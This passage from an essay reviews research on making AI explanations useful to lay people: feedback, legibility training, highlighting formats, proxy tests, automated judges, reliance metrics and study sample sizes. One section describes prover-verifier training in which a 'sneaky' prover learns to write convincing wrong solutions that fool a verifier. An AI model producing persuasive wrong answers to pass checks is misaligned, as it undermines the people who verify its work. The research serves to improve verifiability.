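Designers can also leave part of the explanation for the reader to complete. A partial explanation might draw most of a route through a maze, or quote the passage that bears on a claim without adding a verdict. It helps the reader begin the check, but the reader has to finish it to reach an answer. Warren and colleagues' study gives this idea some indirect support, since participants who received less explanation opened more of the evidence. But they did not make better use of the AI's verdicts. The missing part must also be easy to supply, because a reader who gets stuck would have been better off with the whole explanation.

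### Tell people whether they were right

In most experiments on explanations, participants never learn whether their decisions were correct, so it is hard for them to discover when the AI fails. Someone who checks film reviews with the highlighting classifier might learn from a few corrections that it often misclassifies reviews that begin with praise and end with a complaint. The highlights help because they show what the mistakes have in common.

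Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this effect in the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. They measured how far a person and an AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. The figures are in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| Conditions with AI explanations | Effect sizes | Advantage over the better of the two |
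|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people also had feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone, though the interval for this effect includes zero. The estimated difference between the two conditions was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference, which fits the idea that people need an explanation to learn from their mistakes.

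The evidence is correlational. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none of them varied feedback experimentally. Researchers may give feedback mainly on tasks where the truth is obvious afterwards, and people may do better on such tasks anyway. When Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis accounting for other features of the studies, the effects stayed in the same direction, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. The baseline is also the better of the person and the AI alone, so the analysis does not show how much an explanation adds to a prediction when both come with feedback.

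The conversations with right and wrong assistants are more direct evidence that feedback matters, because people became wary of the consistently wrong assistant only when they saw the correct answers. When correct answers are known, a designer could start with a short practice session on solved cases, including some that show the AI's typical mistakes. Berger and colleagues expect people to learn best when feedback is quick and accurate and the relevant features are visible. Late or unreliable feedback may teach people little or mislead them.

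### Train or prompt models to write checkable answers

Developers can also change how the model writes. If they reward a language model only for right answers, its reasoning may become harder to follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a model that solved school maths problems. As training went on, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

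The remedy used two models. A small one, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger one, the prover, wrote solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earned a reward for convincing the verifier, but the solution had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The researchers repeated this over several rounds and trained each new verifier on the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds.

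The sneaky role makes the verifier learn to tell correct solutions from ones that only look correct. Otherwise, a model could earn its reward by becoming more persuasive. The method aims at two properties from the mathematical theory of proofs. Completeness means that the verifier accepts the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Real models achieve both only approximately.

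The training also made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to check. Over the rounds, contractors judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as before training and much more often correct. The prover was still less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that a model might avoid this loss by reasoning in whatever way works best, then writing a separate solution for the reader to check.

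The sneaky prover also improved, with contractors catching fewer of its mistakes in later rounds of a pilot study, though the study may have had design flaws. As a by-product, then, training produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions. The method also needs problems with known answers, so it is unclear how it would work for questions such as whether a contract is fair.

Prompting a model to write explanations that people can check takes less compute than training it to do so. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to mark the key facts in a question with colours and to use the same colours wherever those facts appeared in the reasoning. They then gave 63 students up to two minutes per answer to judge whether it was right. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw the colours, and the other saw the same kind of text without them.

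| | With colours | Without colours |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45% | 28% |

The colours saved time but made people accept many more wrong answers. A coloured link shows that a number in the reasoning comes from the question, not that the model used it correctly, but readers seem to have taken it as a sign that someone had already checked. On these figures, the colours improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, then in every 100 answers people would reject about five fewer right ones and accept about two more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

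*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that interactive displays helped people check solutions to school maths problems. The 125 participants were all university students. Some read the solutions as ordinary text, while others used displays that kept the question in view, coloured its numbers and let them move through the solution one step at a time. Participants judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with the three interactive displays, the best of which drew the steps as a diagram.

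These scores are less impressive than they look, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong and anyone who rejected them all would have scored 90%. The rates at which people found the faulty step, 66% with text and 85% with the diagram, are more informative. The paper gives the same test statistic, 13.12, for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time, which must be a copying error, but separate comparisons support the results for accuracy and for finding the faulty step. The differences in time were not significant. Each participant saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the displays also make people reject correct solutions.

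The colours may have done no harm here because the task was different. People had to name the wrong step, so they could not stop at a general impression. Most solutions also contained an error, and people may have noticed this pattern after a while.

Adding structure to an explanation does not always make it easier to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. With plain step-by-step text, people located 95.5% of the planted errors and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the sound solutions. When the model first set out a plan and then carried it out, people located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the sound solutions. Each of the 50 participants judged each layout only once, so the difference in false alarms amounts to about three judgements. The gap in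 locating errors is larger and worth testing again. Lim and colleagues also emphasise that people preferred the planned version, but the margin was only 13 votes to 11.

Other tools check the reasoning before the reader sees it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes one that splits each step into small factual questions, searches the web, and attaches passages that support or refute the step. If the sources conflict or the search finds nothing, the tool flags the step as an error and leaves the reader to decide. This should catch more mistakes, but it will also flag true statements that are hard to find online. Readers who see many false alarms may stop looking at the flags.

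### The film review, redesigned

The website's original explanation of "positive" highlighted "gorgeous", "charming" and "lovely". Suppose again that the classifier adds up word scores. The simplest improvement is to show the words that count against "positive" as well as those that count for it, which adds "dull", "checking my watch" and "Save your money". A reader can now see that the review is mixed, but not which side should outweigh the other.

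Next, the website quotes the reviewer's recommendation together with the sentence before it. This is the evidence that comes closest to settling the answer. The neighbouring sentence matters because "Save your money" would mean something else if the reviewer had been discussing the popcorn. The website then adds the classifier's rule, what the rule ignores, and how close the result was:

> The classifier rates this film review positive, but only just (62%). The review ends, "But the story is dull, nothing in it adds up, and I was checking my watch long before the end. Save your money." The classifier starts at 0.3, adds the scores for "gorgeous" (1.3), "charming" (1.0) and "lovely" (0.8), and subtracts the scores for "dull" (1.6), "checking my watch" (0.9) and "save your money" (0.4). The total is 0.5, and the classifier answers "positive" for any total above zero. It does not look for the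 reviewer's recommendation, so it can answer "positive" even when the reviewer advises against the film.

Unlike with the highlights, the reader can now catch the mistake by reading the ending, and can predict the classifier's answer to some changed reviews. For example, removing "Save your money" raises the total to 0.9 and the classifier's confidence in "positive" to 71%. The reader still can't predict the classifier's response to words whose scores are not shown. The 62% is informative only if the website has checked that about 62 of every 100 such answers are right.

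The new explanation is more than twice as long as the review, so reading it takes more effort than classifying the review without it. The first two paragraphs are enough for someone who only wants to know whether "positive" is right, but even they save almost no time with a review this short. The scores and the rule could go behind a link for people who want to know how the classifier works. Quoting the ending of a 1,000-word review would save far more time, but the program that picks the quotation would also have more chances to pick the wrong one.

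Whether a review is positive is partly a matter of judgement. If "positive" means that the reviewer recommends the film, "Save your money" is enough to show that the review is not positive. If it means that the review is favourable overall, a reader who cares most about the photography might disagree with one who cares most about the story. The website should therefore state what its labels mean so that readers can check its answers.

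If a language model wrote the explanation, its wording might also help the reader spot a wrong answer. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared such explanations with the words that simple, transparent classifiers relied on. Explanations of wrong answers mentioned more words that pointed to a different answer than explanations of correct ones did. If a model labels a review positive but its explanation keeps mentioning the dull story, the reader has a reason to read the review. The pattern is only a tendency across many explanations, so it can't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

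### Forecasts that nobody can check

For some tasks, no explanation lets people check the answer before they have to act on it. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant cannot check whether that person will reoffend. Fok and Weld describe two extreme cases. In one, the outcome is unrelated to the available information. In the other, the AI's errors are random, so nothing about a case shows that the AI got it wrong. Forecasts of human behaviour are seldom that extreme, but much of what determines how people behave is not in any file.

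People also learn little from feedback on these predictions, because it may come years later and often never comes. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Even when the outcome is known, it is weak evidence of whether a single forecast was accurate, because a person with a 30% risk of reoffending may or may not reoffend.

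People can still check the facts used in the forecast. A defendant can point out, for example, that the file lists someone else's conviction. An honest explanation would make such objections possible and give the forecast as a frequency, such as "Of 100 people with similar records, about 30 reoffended". It should not present the reasons as proof that this person will be one of the 30.

Another option is to have the AI do only the parts of the work that people can check. Reicherts and colleagues describe a study in which pilots compared direct recommendations with a system that pointed out constraints at nearby airports and left the choice to them. When the AI was wrong, the pilots relied on it less if it had pointed out constraints than if it had made recommendations. Pilots are experts, but the same division of work could suit lay users. Someone choosing a care home for a parent can check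 that a home has a free room and is 20 minutes away by bus, but not a prediction that the parent will be happy there.

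## How can one test whether an explanation works for lay people?

The most reliable test is to have lay people do the task the explanation is meant to help with, and compare their results with those of people who see the same prediction without the explanation. That takes many participants, so researchers often instead ask people how much they like the explanation, have them guess the AI's answer, or use a language model in place of people. Any of these substitutes can make a less helpful explanation look better.

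### Ratings and guessing tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the first two shortcuts in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed online workers photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. People who received explanations saw one kind for half of the plates and the other kind for the rest.

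In the first experiment, 183 people guessed what the AI would decide. Such guessing is a proxy task, because it stands in for the decision the AI is supposed to support. In the second experiment, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received the AI's advice with explanations.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing the AI's decision** | | |
| Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
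| Share of people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the fat content** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share of people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. When they made the decision themselves, most preferred the ingredient lists, although they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. The scores from the guessing task didn't show this weakness. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

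The evidence against ratings is stronger than the evidence against guessing tasks. Neither the guessing scores nor overall accuracy on the real decisions differed significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so the guessing scores were consistent with the average result. Participants also saw the explanation of each AI decision while guessing it, which stricter simulation tests don't allow.

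People with explanations also judged 74% of the plates correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's advice (p = 0.02). This result needs more caution because the advice-only group had only 19 people, and the statistical test treated all 2,016 answers from the two groups as independent, although each person gave 24. A few people who knew a lot about food could have shifted the result considerably.

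Interviews can mislead as well. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people do the real task in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, unlike most online participants. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud made people put in more effort than they normally would.

### Feeling able to predict the AI

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures how predictable an AI system feels. People rate six statements, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior", from 1 to 7, and the average is their score. The researchers narrowed 60 statements down to these six with the help of experts, interviews and a test with 200 people.

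They then tried the questionnaire on another 200 people with a classifier that adds up word scores, much like the one for film reviews. Participants saw how it classified 20 short restaurant reviews and predicted how it would classify new ones. Some saw no explanation, some saw the important words highlighted and some saw the same information as a bar chart. Two further groups also saw no explanations, and for them the researchers made the classifier harder to predict by adding random noise to the word scores.

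The noise made people's predictions worse, but they did not feel that the classifier was any less predictable. Highlights made the classifier feel more predictable than bar charts did, but people's predictions were no more accurate. The correlation between how predictable the classifier felt and how accurately people predicted its output was only 0.05. Schuff and colleagues report that the feeling predicts accuracy, but only in a statistical model that also accounts for trust and several other factors. Each combination of format and noise had just 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of explanations on accuracy.

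A high score on the questionnaire shows only that people think they know what the AI will do. The score is still useful alongside a test of their predictions, because a large gap between the two reveals overconfidence. A question about trust can't replace the questionnaire, because the two can favor different explanation formats. People felt the classifier was more predictable with highlights than with bar charts, but they trusted it less with highlights.

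People may have overlooked the noise because they could judge the restaurant reviews themselves and mistook this ability for knowledge of the classifier. The questionnaire worked better in the earlier test, in which an invented system sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. People had no opinion about where a blue circle belonged, and their scores varied with how predictable the system was.

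### Language models that ignore the explanation

Developers increasingly leave people out of the test. Industry practitioners interviewed for *ExCritique* (2026) said automated judges are almost always the default for evaluating generated text, because collecting human ratings takes too long. They also found the judges' scores hard to interpret.

An automated reader can score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict the answers of text classifiers, such as one that infers people's professions from their biographies. The readers usually saw some of the classifier's earlier answers, with or without explanations, before predicting its answers to new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so a reader that always gave the correct answer for the text would score 50%.

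On several datasets, readers scored above 70% at predicting the classifier's answers when they had seen only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. If the classifier is right half the time, a reader that matches all its right answers must also match 40% of its mistakes to reach 70% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). A reader can do this without knowing anything about the classifier, presumably because both misread the same ambiguous texts.

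Explanations improved these scores only slightly. One method associated dentists with the terms "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as a concept that counted against the answer "dentist". The first set of terms is more informative, but readers averaged 71.2% with either method on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Instructing readers to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse. Poché and colleagues suspect the readers mostly solved the task themselves.

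Hiding the names of the answers is an obvious remedy, but it can reward explanations that merely reveal those names. If the classifier's answers are "Class 0" and "Class 1", a reader can't simply decide that a biography describes a surgeon, and has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. When Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only named the class, such as "surgeon" for "Class 0", it beat every other concept-based explanation they tested.

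This is another case of label leakage. A reader who knows that "Class 0" means "surgeon" still can't tell whether a given biography belongs to a surgeon, or when the classifier will be wrong. So an explanation can be very easy to match to a prediction and still be useless. Tests that hide the class names should include, as a control, an explanation that reveals only the name. If a method does no better than this control, the test gives no evidence that the method explains anything.

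The readers in these experiments were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, and the tasks were probably familiar from their training. Larger models did benefit from reading explanations in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues.

Explanations also help readers more when they can't solve the task from general knowledge. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a small model followed planted rules, such as reacting only if certain trigger words appeared together. Explanations that scored each word separately didn't show whether the small model needed all the words or just one. When the explanations also showed how pairs of words interacted, one reader model's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 98.2% and another's from 74.5% to 96.4%, but a third barely improved and a fourth didn't improve at all. The same explanation can therefore look excellent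 or useless depending on which model reads it, and nobody knows in advance which of these models a lay person resembles.

### Choosing explanations with automated readers

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) are more optimistic in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They ran adapted versions of five human studies with 14 language models as the participants. They expected the models only to rank the explanations in the same order as people did, not to match people's scores. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. GPT-5 mini had the highest correlation, at 0.88.

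A model can rank explanations correctly even if all its scores are wrong. Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 61% with another, while the model scores 90% and 88%. The model's scores are 26 and 27 points too high, but the ranking stays the same because these errors differ by one point, less than the three-point gap between the human scores. In general, the ranking is certain to stay the same only if the model's errors differ by less than the human scores do.

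The average correlation is less impressive than it looks. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three conditions has a 50% chance of correlating positively with the true ordering and a one in six chance of matching it exactly. Kenny and colleagues also treat the human rankings as fixed, although they are uncertain. In a study that taught people about blood alcohol, the three groups scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, so another sample of people might have produced a different order. Kenny and colleagues left a second test of reliance, on biographies, out of the main results because the models were already very accurate without advice, the same problem that Poché and colleagues found.

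For explanations aimed at lay users, the greater obstacle is that the differences are small. On average, an explanation adds about one percentage point to the accuracy people achieve with the prediction alone. To be sure of detecting which condition is better, an automated reader's errors in the two conditions would have to differ by less than one point. Automated readers are therefore least dependable for small differences, which are also the most expensive to measure with people. They are better suited to weeding out poor explanations before a human study, and Kenny and colleagues likewise recommend them as a complement to user testing.

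Researchers can also train a model to predict what people decide after reading a text and an explanation. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains such a predictor on an average of 3.9 human decisions per pair of text and explanation, then uses it to improve the explanations. The predictor was less accurate when the researchers removed the explanation, so its predictions depended at least partly on the explanation. However, the language model that writes the explanations may learn to exploit the predictor's errors, so the finished explanations still need to be tested with new people.

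When a language model judges explanations, its ratings depend heavily on the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three judges on explanations of why a request had been denied. Asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave between 84% and 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings hardly distinguished explanations that would get the request approved if the person acted on them from explanations that would not. Asked directly whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna rated a useful explanation above a useless one about 97% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B did so only 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers could tell the good judge from the bad one only because they could check the outcome exactly.

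### What counts as relying on the AI correctly?

Even an experiment in which real people make real decisions needs a standard for judging those decisions. Fok and Weld distinguish two standards. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's answer when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the answer whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person.

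They mention a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but can fail in snow. Suppose a photographer on a ski slope overrides it when the automatic setting would have been fine this time. By the outcome-graded standard, the photographer relied on the camera too little, but by the strategy-graded standard, the decision was sensible.

The strategy-graded standard is fairer but harder to apply, because researchers need to know how accurate both the AI and the person are on similar cases. They could group questions with similar confidence scores, estimate both accuracies in each group, and check whether people accept the AI's answers in the groups where it is more accurate than they are. The outcome-graded standard is easy to apply, but it can hide poor performance because it counts people as relying on the AI "appropriately" when they reject its wrong answer and then give a different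 wrong answer.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreement on how to define or calculate it, so a single reliance score is hard to compare across studies. The rates at which people accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones are much easier to interpret.

### Could participants have found the right answer?

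Experiments often conclude that people relied on an AI too much or too little. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined whether participants had enough information to work out the best decision. They reviewed 46 experiments on decisions with AI support, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information, and three of those did so in only some of their conditions.

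They illustrate the problem with an imagined experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight. An AI predicts whether the flight will be delayed, and participants are told that it is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. Participants lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one.

That missing number can change the best decision. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a prediction of "delayed" is right 80% of the time, and people should not book. If only 10% are delayed, the AI correctly labels 8 out of 100 flights as delayed and wrongly labels another 18. The prediction is then right 8 times out of 26, or 31%, so people who look only at the prediction should book. A participant who ignores the AI may therefore be making a mistake or may have assumed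 that delays are rare.

Researchers can fix this by first showing participants solved cases, or by stating how likely each prediction is to be right. Hullman and colleagues also recommend paying participants by the same rule researchers use to judge them, which only 7 of the 39 experiments did throughout. With a flat fee, participants have to guess whether a missed delay is worse than a missed flight.

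Comparisons between people with and without explanations remain valid despite this criticism. If researchers assign people to groups at random, a difference in accuracy shows that the explanation had an effect. But the researchers can't claim that either group decided irrationally.

### A sound study

Before the film-review website tests its redesigned explanation, which quotes the end of the review and gives the classifier's confidence, word scores and rule, it should check that people have room to improve at the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes calculating how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the information about each case than without it, then how much of that benefit people already achieve. An ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation calculated only from the case and the prediction, because it would already have used all the information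 in them. Such an explanation can help people only by making that information easier to use. The website should therefore test the explanation on long reviews, since it can add little to short ones.

It then assigns people at random to four groups. One group sees only the reviews, a second also sees the classifier's predictions, a third sees the predictions with their confidence scores, and a fourth sees the predictions with the new explanation. The third group is the baseline for the new explanation, which includes the confidence score. Comparisons with the first two groups show what the predictions and the scores contribute by themselves.

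The classifier should be right on half of the reviews, so that the study measures people's responses to right and wrong predictions equally well. The website should report separately how often people accept right predictions and how often they reject wrong ones, because the explanation that scores higher on this balanced set may not be the better one for a classifier that is usually right.

People are also likely to be more suspicious of a classifier that is often wrong, so the results will apply only approximately to everyday use. The website has to tell participants how often the classifier errs in the study, not just how often it errs in general. Hullman and colleagues found that experimenters commonly stated an accuracy that differed from the one participants experienced.

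The website should also record how long people take, because an explanation that halves the time without changing accuracy is still useful. Afterwards, participants can predict the classifier's answers to new reviews, shown without predictions or explanations. The website should report these guesses separately from people's accuracy at the task, as *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) does for photographs of birds. Questions about trust and satisfaction can come last, to help interpret the results.

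Participants should be lay people. The 28 volunteers in the first simulation study by Hong and Roth were all university students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, and 18 of them used language models very frequently. The people running the website should choose their main comparison before collecting data, and their analysis should account for each participant judging many reviews.

### How many people does it take?

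The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For the average benefit of explanations, where *d* is 0.09, this gives about 1,940 people per group. The four groups together need about 7,760, slightly more than the 7,706 people in all the experiments that Haag pooled. At the $5 per person that Buçinca and colleagues paid for their decision task, the participants alone would cost almost $39,000.

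The next table applies the same formula, adjusted for unequal groups where necessary, to some of the comparisons in actual experiments.

| Experiment | People in the two groups | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | 20 and 20 | 0.89 |
| Schuff and colleagues, restaurant reviews | 25 and 25 | 0.79 |
| Buçinca and colleagues, fat content | 19 and 65 | 0.73 |
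| Spitzer and colleagues, buildings | 40 and 40 | 0.63 |
| Chu and colleagues, ages | 83 and 83 | 0.43 |

Even the largest of these experiments could reliably detect only a difference nearly five times the average benefit.

Researchers can recruit fewer participants if each person works both with and without explanations. If participants' scores with and without explanations have a correlation of 0.5, about 970 people are enough, instead of 3,880 split between two groups. But people may use what they learned from the explanations when they work without them. Giving each person more questions also reduces the number of participants needed, because it makes individual scores less noisy.

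Most designers don't need to detect a benefit as small as *d* = 0.09. If the website would adopt the longer explanation only if it raised accuracy by at least 5 percentage points, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, then *d* is about 0.45 and fewer than 80 people per group are enough.
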